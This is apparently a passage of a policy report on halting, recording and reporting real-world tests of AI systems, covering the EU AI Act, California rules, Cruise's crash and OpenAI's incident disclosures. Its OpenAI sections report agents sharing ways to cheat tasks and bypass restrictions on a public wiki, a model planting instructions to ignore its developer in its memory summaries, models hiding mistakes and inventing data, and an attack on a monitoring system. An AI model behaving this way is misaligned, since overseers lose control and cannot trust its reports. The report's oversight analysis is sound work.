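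The most important change would be to bind developers to the committee's decision on whether a test can restart. Drug sponsors can reject a committee's advice, but they expect a regulator to examine the trial's conduct before approving the drug. In the EU, the developer of an ordinary hiring tool can check its own compliance before selling it, so it risks less by ignoring a committee. However, a cautious committee with binding power could block a good system and bear none of the loss. A small company may also be unable to pay five experts, but several companies could share one standing committee if no member has a stake in any of them.

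### National regulators in the EU

A market surveillance authority can order changes to a test, suspend it or terminate it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 76*, it may suspend or terminate a test after a report of a serious incident, or when it has other grounds to think that the test breaks the conditions in Articles 60 and 61. It can end a test without first trying a change or waiting for the developer's own mitigation to fail. But it is not required to act, because the wording is "may".

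An authority that uses these powers must give its reasons and explain how the developer can challenge the decision. The order applies only in the authority's own country. If hospitals in France and Germany are testing the tool and the French authority stops the trial, it must send its reasons to the German authority, which then makes its own decision.

Regulators are slow mainly because they depend on reports. Article 73 gives a developer up to 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death. The EU's general market surveillance rules, which probably apply here, normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority issues an order. If the developer took 15 days to report an incident and then had 10 working days to respond, about a month would pass and the triage tool would rate about 1,450 more patients. In urgent cases the authority can act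 first and hear the company afterwards. It can also inspect the test remotely or on site without warning, which is its best chance of finding harm that nobody has reported.

Since the summer of 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act at EU level, may be responsible for some tests. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it exclusively responsible for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. If OpenAI tested recruitment software based on its own model in France, the AI Office would seem to have the power to stop the test. Yet under Article 60 of the Act, the developer must still submit its testing plan to the national authority, and the amendments do not explain how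 the two rules work together.

A national authority that suspects a breach in such a case can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must say without undue delay, and within four months at most, whether it will use its powers. A test can last up to six months before any extension, so it could be two-thirds over by the time the AI Office replies.

### Stopping a test in a sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, the authority agrees the plan with the developer and supervises the work, so it should learn of problems sooner. When effective mitigation is impossible, Article 57(11) lets the authority suspend the test permanently (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter VI*), which in effect terminates it. The authority can also waive the six-month limit and the condition on protecting vulnerable subjects, so its power to stop a test matters more in a sandbox than outside one.

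The Commission adopted detailed rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026, and they were published the next day, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a Norwegian notice of the regulation. Member States have until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox.

The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) let an authority treat mitigation as impossible if the developer had breached the sandbox plan, if a significant risk could not be effectively mitigated, or if the developer had asked for a halt and given reasons. The first condition would have let an authority stop a developer that broke its plan, even if the resulting risk was easy to fix. The draft required authorities to inform the AI Office only of "such a termination". In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor asked the Commission to use its terms consistently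 and to make clear that the duty to inform also covers temporary halts.

The final regulation seems to have settled that point. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report, authorities must give the AI Office their reasons for any temporary or permanent suspension without undue delay. It also says they must suspend a project that poses serious risks nobody can remedy. If that is accurate, the Commission has turned the power to suspend into a duty in the worst cases, though an authority still has to judge whether a remedy exists.

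Sandboxes for other products may get similar procedures. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that EU governments have agreed a non-binding recommendation calling for ways to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm.

### California's graduated powers

California's road-testing rules give its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) options between doing nothing and closing a programme. The department can suspend or revoke a company's permit, and since April 2026 it can also limit a fleet's size, speed, driving area and the weather in which it operates. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes these limits as targeted restrictions for public safety. The department used this approach in November 2026, when it barred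 Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets. Smaller restrictions make it easier to act early, because a regulator that can only revoke a permit may see that as excessive for a moderate fault and hesitate.

The rules also let local emergency officials act much faster. They can declare a temporary zone around a fire or a police operation, and within two minutes of getting the message, the company must direct its cars to leave. The official does not need to know whether or why the cars are dangerous there. A company that ignores the order may face permit restrictions or a suspension.

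This works because the cars are connected to their operator and the order covers a small area. The triage plan could similarly give the hospital's duty manager and the regulator a telephone number that someone at the developer always answers, and the developer could promise to hide the ratings within an hour of a call.

### Binding thresholds or judgment

A stopping threshold can bind the people who run a test or merely advise them. The main argument for binding thresholds is that people judge badly when they stand to lose a lot by stopping. In January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in cold weather. Managers reversed that advice, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. A temperature limit that nobody could waive would have prevented the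 launch.

Binding thresholds also protect people from being judged in hindsight. After a death, the case for stopping looks obvious, but a developer that stayed within an agreed limit can show that continuing was reasonable at the time. An engineer who ordered a costly halt that proved unnecessary can use the same rule to justify the decision.

However, a threshold counts only the harms that people thought of when they set it. The triage plan counts patients left in severe pain, so if a fault attached ratings to the wrong patients' records, the plan would miss it until a patient was left in severe pain. If five harms stop the trial, staff may also start to regard four as acceptable.

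Judgment can also prevent a mistaken stop. In a British leukaemia trial that began in the 1990s, early results suggested that an extra course of chemotherapy roughly halved the risk of death. The committee found the effect too large to believe and let the trial continue, and by the end the difference had disappeared. If a binding rule had stopped the trial, later patients might have had an extra course of toxic treatment with no benefit.

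That test was stopped because of benefit. Mistakenly stopping a test because of suspected harm usually does less damage. Even if the triage tool catches one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients, a needless two-day halt would cause only about 0.1 missed heart attacks on average. Because the expected damage is so small, the stopping threshold can be binding, but it should not be for a device that keeps someone alive.

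The best arrangement for most tests is to halt automatically when the threshold is crossed and to let staff halt earlier for reasons nobody foresaw. A nurse who dislikes the tool could misuse this power by halting the test every night, but managers would see the pattern in the log and could deal with it. Once the threshold is crossed, only an outside committee or regulator can approve a restart.

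### How liability affects the decision

Article 60(9) makes the developer liable for damage caused during a test. This gives the developer a reason to stop early, because every further injury can bring another claim, and claims over injuries that happen after the first warning are the hardest to defend in court.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for harm. An injured patient will struggle to prove that a developer knew about a defect if the developer never searched its logs. Developers may worry, too, that halting a test will look like an admission of fault. American federal courts reduce that worry by generally not letting claimants use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence.

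The EU's new product-liability rules treat software as a product and can make its maker liable without proof of fault. They cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the AI Act, a system under test has not reached the market, and a developer might argue that the same holds under the liability rules. But those rules have their own definitions, which include products supplied free of charge for use, so a court might disagree.

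Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can fine the developers it supervises for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them, which would include the duty to mitigate, suspend or terminate. For other developers, the penalty for breaching Article 60 depends largely on national law, because the Act's own list of finable breaches omits it.

Sandbox participants have more protection. They remain liable for damage to third parties, but under Article 57(12) the authorities may not fine them for breaching the AI Act if they observe the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers breaches of other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance. A developer can therefore report a problem early without risking a fine, which should help the authority stop a harmful test sooner.

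How well this works depends on the plan. If the plan requires a halt after one unexpected death and the developer continues testing, the developer loses its protection. If the plan has no stopping threshold, the developer can continue after a death and probably keep its protection, at least until the authority intervenes. The Commission's 2025 draft required a procedure for serious incidents only where it was "considered necessary and appropriate" given the risks. An authority that accepts a plan without a threshold also makes it harder for itself to stop the test later, because doing so would mean admitting that it had approved a bad plan.

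## Justifying and recording the decision

A decision to continue a test after a harm needs the same record as a decision to stop it. When a test stops, the ratings disappear from the nurses' screens, the hospital calls in extra staff and the regulator gets a notice. Continuing leaves no trace unless somebody writes down the reasons. If a second patient dies a month later, the family will ask why the hospital was still using the tool, and the developer may discover that nobody ever made a decision.

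The record also helps people who make later decisions, since they may not have been there the first time. With a shared log, the people who restarted OpenAI's hacking evaluations in July 2026 might have known what another team had seen in May.

### Contents of a decision record

The record starts with what the developer knew. For each fact, it needs to show both when the event happened and when the decision-makers learned of it. Suppose a patient gets a low rating on Monday and complains on Tuesday, but the developer doesn't hear about the complaint until Thursday. Without both times, a decision to continue on Wednesday will later look as if the developer ignored the complaint. The record should also list what nobody knew yet, such as whether the patient needed extra treatment.

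The record should copy the threshold from the testing plan, give the current count and state how far the count is from the limit. If someone has changed the threshold since the trial began, the record should give the date, the reason and the name of whoever agreed to the change. If the plan has no threshold for what happened, the record should state that the decision rests on judgement.

The developer then lists the options it considered and why it rejected each one. If it suspends the test, it should explain why a smaller measure would not have protected patients. If it continues, it should explain why it did not need to stop. An outsider should be able to check the reasons, so the developer should write "The filter takes four days to install, and five affected patients arrive each day" rather than only a conclusion such as "A halt would be disproportionate."

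The record also names the person who made the decision and anyone who disagreed, and it quotes each objection directly. People whose view prevailed tend to make objections sound minor when they summarize them. Quoting objectors gives them some protection too, since they can show later that they raised concerns.

Finally, the developer records what would reverse the decision and when someone will next review it. A developer that continues the trial might write that one more case in any patient will halt it, while one that halts might list the findings that would clear the tool. A developer that sets these conditions later will be tempted to choose ones that the evidence already meets.

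Justifying and recording the decision should not delay a halt. The person who stops the test can write one line at the time, and the developer can complete the entry within a day. Nobody should overwrite an entry. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the correction gets its own date.

Company lawyers may object that an injured patient's lawyer could quote a written record. They are right, and people who expect a court to read their words will also write less frankly. For this reason, American law protects some internal hospital safety reports from use in lawsuits, but the AI Act has no such protection. However, a lack of records also weakens a company's defense. Where the EU's new product-liability rules apply, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if it does not. A developer can defend its decision much more easily if it recorded sensible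 reasons at the time than if it has to reconstruct them for a judge.

### Deadlines for reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act sets reporting deadlines for high-risk systems on the market, and Article 60(7) applies the same procedure to real-world tests. In the text that the European Commission publishes, the developer must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest dates are:

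- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a link is enough to require a report
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several Member States

These are maximum periods. A developer that confirms the link on the third day cannot wait until the fifteenth.

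The time limit runs from when the developer "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. In the triage trial, it might therefore start when the hospital becomes aware. If a ward suspects on Monday that the tool contributed to a death and takes nine days to tell the developer, the developer may have one day left. The 24-hour duty in the agreement with the hospital therefore protects the developer as well as the patients.

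Article 73 lets the developer send an incomplete report and finish it later, so uncertainty does not excuse a late one. After reporting, the developer must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must tell the Commission about the incident immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification. If the incident breached fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. For example, an equality body could learn that the triage tool had underrated patients with foreign names.

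### Preserving evidence during an urgent fix

The duty to mitigate immediately can conflict with Article 73(6), which bars investigations that alter the system before the developer has told the authorities. Engineers who replace a faulty model within the hour protect the next patient but may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

The developer can usually avoid this conflict. Article 73(6) requires the developer to inform the authorities but not to wait for permission, so a short message before the update is enough. Containment measures that leave the model unchanged, such as hiding the triage tool's ratings, avoid the problem altogether.

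The Commission's draft guidance counts software updates among the changes that need prior notice. A developer might argue that a patch installed only to protect patients is not an "investigation", so the bar does not apply to it, and the wording could be read that way. But sending a message takes almost no effort, so the developer would gain little by relying on that argument.

Stopping harm and preserving evidence are harder to reconcile when the safest step is to wipe a machine. In July 2026, OpenAI lost its agents' message board when it rebuilt the service the agents were misusing. Copying the service first would have left the agents with a way out for longer. A developer can avoid that choice by building, before the test, a switch that isolates a machine without turning it off.

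Engineers can also compute a hash of each saved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send the hashes to the hospital or the regulator on the day of the halt. An investigator can later recompute the hashes to check that the files have not been changed since then.

When an AI agent is tested, it may write some of the evidence itself. An agent that works for hours summarizes its progress so that it can continue after its memory fills up. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that inserted instructions to ignore its developer into 27 of these summaries. During the training of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing data. An investigator who read only the summaries could be misled about what happened.

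METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the software that records what agents do as security-critical. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Raw logs therefore belong in storage that the system under test cannot access.

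The AI Act will require developers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months once its high-risk rules apply. That may be shorter than patient follow-up in the triage trial, so the plan should base the retention period on the length of follow-up.

### Notice that a test has stopped

Article 60(8) sets no deadline for telling the national authority about a suspension or termination. The developer must also update the test's entry in the EU database. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the list of information required for the entry, which includes an identification number, the names of the developer and deployers, a description of the system, a summary of the plan, and information on any suspension or termination. The European Commission's *Annex IX* requires developers to keep these details up to date, without giving a number of days.

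The entry need not explain why the test stopped. Patients and other hospitals normally cannot read it either, because Article 71 allows only the Commission and the market surveillance authorities to see entries for real-world tests unless the developer agrees to publish them. A hospital about to try a similar triage tool could therefore not learn that a trial elsewhere had ended after patients were harmed.

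The EU's Medical Device Regulation is much stricter about clinical studies. A sponsor that halts a study or ends it early on safety grounds must inform every Member State where it is running, and must do so within 24 hours. If the grounds are not safety-related, the sponsor has 15 days and must give a justification. Within three months of the halt, it must submit a report on the study and a summary that the device's intended users can understand, both of which become public immediately. These duties apply to the triage tool's trial if the tool counts as a medical device and the trial as a clinical study.

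A day is reasonable for such a notice. The sponsor only has to report a decision it has already made, and the other countries need to know quickly because their patients may face the same danger. Nothing about AI systems makes this reporting harder, so a developer whose system is not a medical device could adopt the 24-hour limit in its own plan.

### Reporting rules for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models face different rules under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

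The law defines such incidents narrowly. It covers deaths or injuries that follow from a loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, who thinks the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the incidents at OpenAI.

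In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice that OpenAI and others have signed sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report the most serious disruptions of infrastructure and ten days to report a death. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the limits as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

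After the first report, the code requires signatories to update the authorities at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep their records for at least five years. Article 73 requires a complete report but sets no deadline for it.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest incidents | National authority |
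| AI Act, Article 60(8) | Suspension or end of a test | None | National authority |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Halt of a study for safety | 24 hours | Every Member State where the study runs |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if lives are in danger |
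| EU code of practice | Serious incident with one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Three of these rules apply only to incidents above a certain severity. The other two, Article 60(8) and the Medical Device Regulation's rule on halts, apply only once a test has stopped. None of the five requires a developer to explain a decision to continue after a lesser harm.

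### Cruise and the incomplete account

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its driverless permits in California in October 2023, partly because officials did not get a full account of a crash. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

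Cruise met the California DMV the next day. According to the department's suspension order of 24 October, the video Cruise showed ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the remaining footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the cars were unsafe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown the officials the whole video.

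The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024. It said more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Staff at those meetings had meant to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone.

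The first two written reports that Cruise filed with NHTSA also left out the dragging. In September 2024 the agency imposed a $1.5 million penalty. In November Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms.

The consequences for Cruise went beyond the fines. It took all its driverless cars off the road two days after the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi programme in December 2024. The incomplete account does not explain all of this, since the DMV had a separate safety ground for its order and General Motors cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. But the misrepresentation finding gave the DMV a reason to doubt anything Cruise told it about a fix.

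A single written account might have prevented much of the damage. People at Cruise knew the car had moved a second time, but those who spoke to officials relied on a video to show it. If they had read from one agreed timeline that included the second movement, a bad connection would not have mattered.

Cruise also kept its driverless cars running for three weeks after it knew about the dragging. That decision may have been defensible. When Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars in November, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet had driven a million miles in those three weeks, the chance of another such crash would have been between about 1% and 10%. To justify continuing, Cruise would have had to weigh that risk against the drawbacks of stopping the fleet, or of telling cars to stay still after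 any contact with a person. It did not give the public a justification at the time.

### OpenAI's silence about the German wiki

The dispute over OpenAI's agents and the German wiki also concerns an unpublished decision. According to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, the episode began in May 2026. The agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, to share ways to cheat on tasks, bypass OpenAI's restrictions and mask their behaviour. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

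OpenAI did not make this public. In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters published their findings on 4 September, though company officials had known for weeks. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted a wider inquiry into such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

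The company defended its silence by saying that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already disclosed. The Next Web considers this distinction real because the break-in at Hugging Face had security consequences for another company, whereas the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding. It adds that the episode does not fit neatly into any category in the EU code.

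The second half of the defence is weaker. If agents keep doing something the company has already reported, that suggests its earlier response did not work. The site also belonged to someone outside the company, and its moderator was deleting pages while the agents replaced them. At the least, OpenAI could have told the site's operators as soon as it knew.

Politicians and regulators had trouble establishing basic facts. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report was sent. That date would show whether OpenAI told the regulator before the press found out. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. A dated record of who knew, who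 objected and why the company stayed silent would have answered most of these questions for anyone entitled to see it.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six incidents. The framework uses "misalignment" for behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company had often waited until it could collect several cases into one report or add them to the documentation for a new model.

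Any employee can now flag a suspected case. As Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* explains, investigators then assess what happened, what they do not yet know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. They place the case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
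| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying third parties | No fixed limit |

Six business days are at least eight calendar days, and 12 are at least 16, so the second track is slightly slower than the EU's general limit for serious incidents. But these reports go to the public, whereas reports under the AI Act go to regulators, and the framework also covers behaviour that has harmed nobody. If the count starts only once investigators have assigned a track, a case could wait for weeks before the count begins.

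OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, though security or legal obligations can delay the details. If reviewers decide against publishing a case, an employee who disagrees can take it to senior leadership, Fried and Sabin report. This appeal is useful, but it ends inside the company. Reuters reported that company officials had already known about the wiki case and kept quiet.

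A larger weakness is that the slow track, for complex cases that involve third parties, is the only one without a deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have gone there, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The wiki also belonged to a third party, so the incident that prompted the framework might have ended up there too. OpenAI has a fair reason for not promising a date, since a company whose systems are still open to attack needs time to repair them before the details become public. It could still promise an initial notice within 12 business days for every case.

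The published reports describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI found the problem and what it will do next. They do not have to include the threshold OpenAI applied, the responses it rejected, who made the decision or any disagreement. A reader can learn that a model uploaded files without permission, but not why OpenAI continued or stopped the training run.

The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. It described the six reports as an initial set and warned that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The earliest case dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that competitors Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. According to the article, OpenAI is working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government, which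 would at least give someone outside the company a full account.

### A worked record for the triage trial

Suppose the triage trial records its fourth harm within the first 500 uses. A harm here is a low-rated patient who waits in severe pain past the hospital's limit. The fourth harm puts the running score over the stopping boundary of 2.77. The third harm must have come after the 463rd use, because three harms by then would already have stopped the trial.

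In this example the hospital records the first harm on the third day and the second on the seventh. The third comes on the morning of the tenth day, after 468 uses, when the score reaches 2.76. If it had come five patients sooner, the trial would have stopped. The developer decides to continue with a change, and that evening, after 495 uses, the fourth harm arrives. The log therefore contains two decisions on one day:

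| | Third harm: continue with a change | Fourth harm: suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the harm report | Day 10, 08:40 | Day 10, 22:35 |
| What the team knows | Three harms in 468 uses. All three patients used an interpreter, as about one patient in ten does | Four harms in 495 uses. The fourth patient did not use an interpreter |
| What nobody knows yet | Why the tool underrates these patients | Whether the four cases share a cause, and whether the fourth patient needed extra treatment |
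| Threshold | Stop at 2.77. The score is 2.76 | Stop at 2.77. The score is 4.07 |
| Weaker options and why they failed | Continue unchanged: the next patient with an interpreter would face a known danger | Keep the morning's change: it would not have protected the fourth patient. Recheck low ratings: nobody has measured how many errors a recheck catches. Restore an earlier version: there has been no update since the trial began |
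| Stronger options and why they were unnecessary | Suspend: the score is under the limit and the harm seems confined to one group | Terminate: this is the first halt, and the cause is unknown |
| Decision | From 11:00, nurses rate patients with interpreters without the tool | At 22:45 the senior nurse hides all ratings. The tool keeps running in the background |
| Who decided | The developer's safety lead, with the hospital's duty manager | The plan requires the halt. Two committee members will review it within a day |
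| Who disagreed | The trial statistician wanted to suspend, because harm to recent patients may not have come to light | The developer's product manager thinks the fourth patient's pain was moderate |
| What would reverse it | Any further harm halts the trial. Next review in 24 hours | The committee may lift the halt early if reviewers who do not know the count reject at least two of the four cases. Otherwise the usual conditions for resuming apply, and the trial ends after 90 days if the developer has not met them |
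| Evidence | Copies of the model, its settings and the logs for the three patients | Copies of all inputs and logs, with automatic deletion off. Nobody changes the model |
| Patients | A doctor calls all three | A nurse reassesses the low-rated patients still waiting. Doctors review about 300 earlier low ratings, starting with the 30 or so patients who used an interpreter |
| Notices | The committee, by noon. No legal duty | The authority and the ethics committee, within 24 hours, and an update to the EU database. If the fourth patient needed extra treatment, the developer must also report a serious incident, by day 25 at the latest |

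The morning decision followed the plan but was still a poor one. The plan counted each use as harmless immediately, although complaints can take a week to arrive. If it had counted only the patients who had left more than a week earlier, the score after the third harm would have been about 3.8, and the trial would have stopped before the fourth patient came in. The log records the statistician's objection, so the committee can see that the rule was at fault and correct it before anyone restarts the trial.

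The product manager's objection matters less because the record fixed the conditions for reversing the halt. If reviewers reject the fourth case, the score falls to 2.68, just under the limit, and the developer could claim that the trial should never have stopped. Under the recorded condition, however, one rejected case is not enough to lift the halt early. Two would lower the score to 1.29, less than half the limit, and the committee could then reasonably let the nurses see the ratings again.
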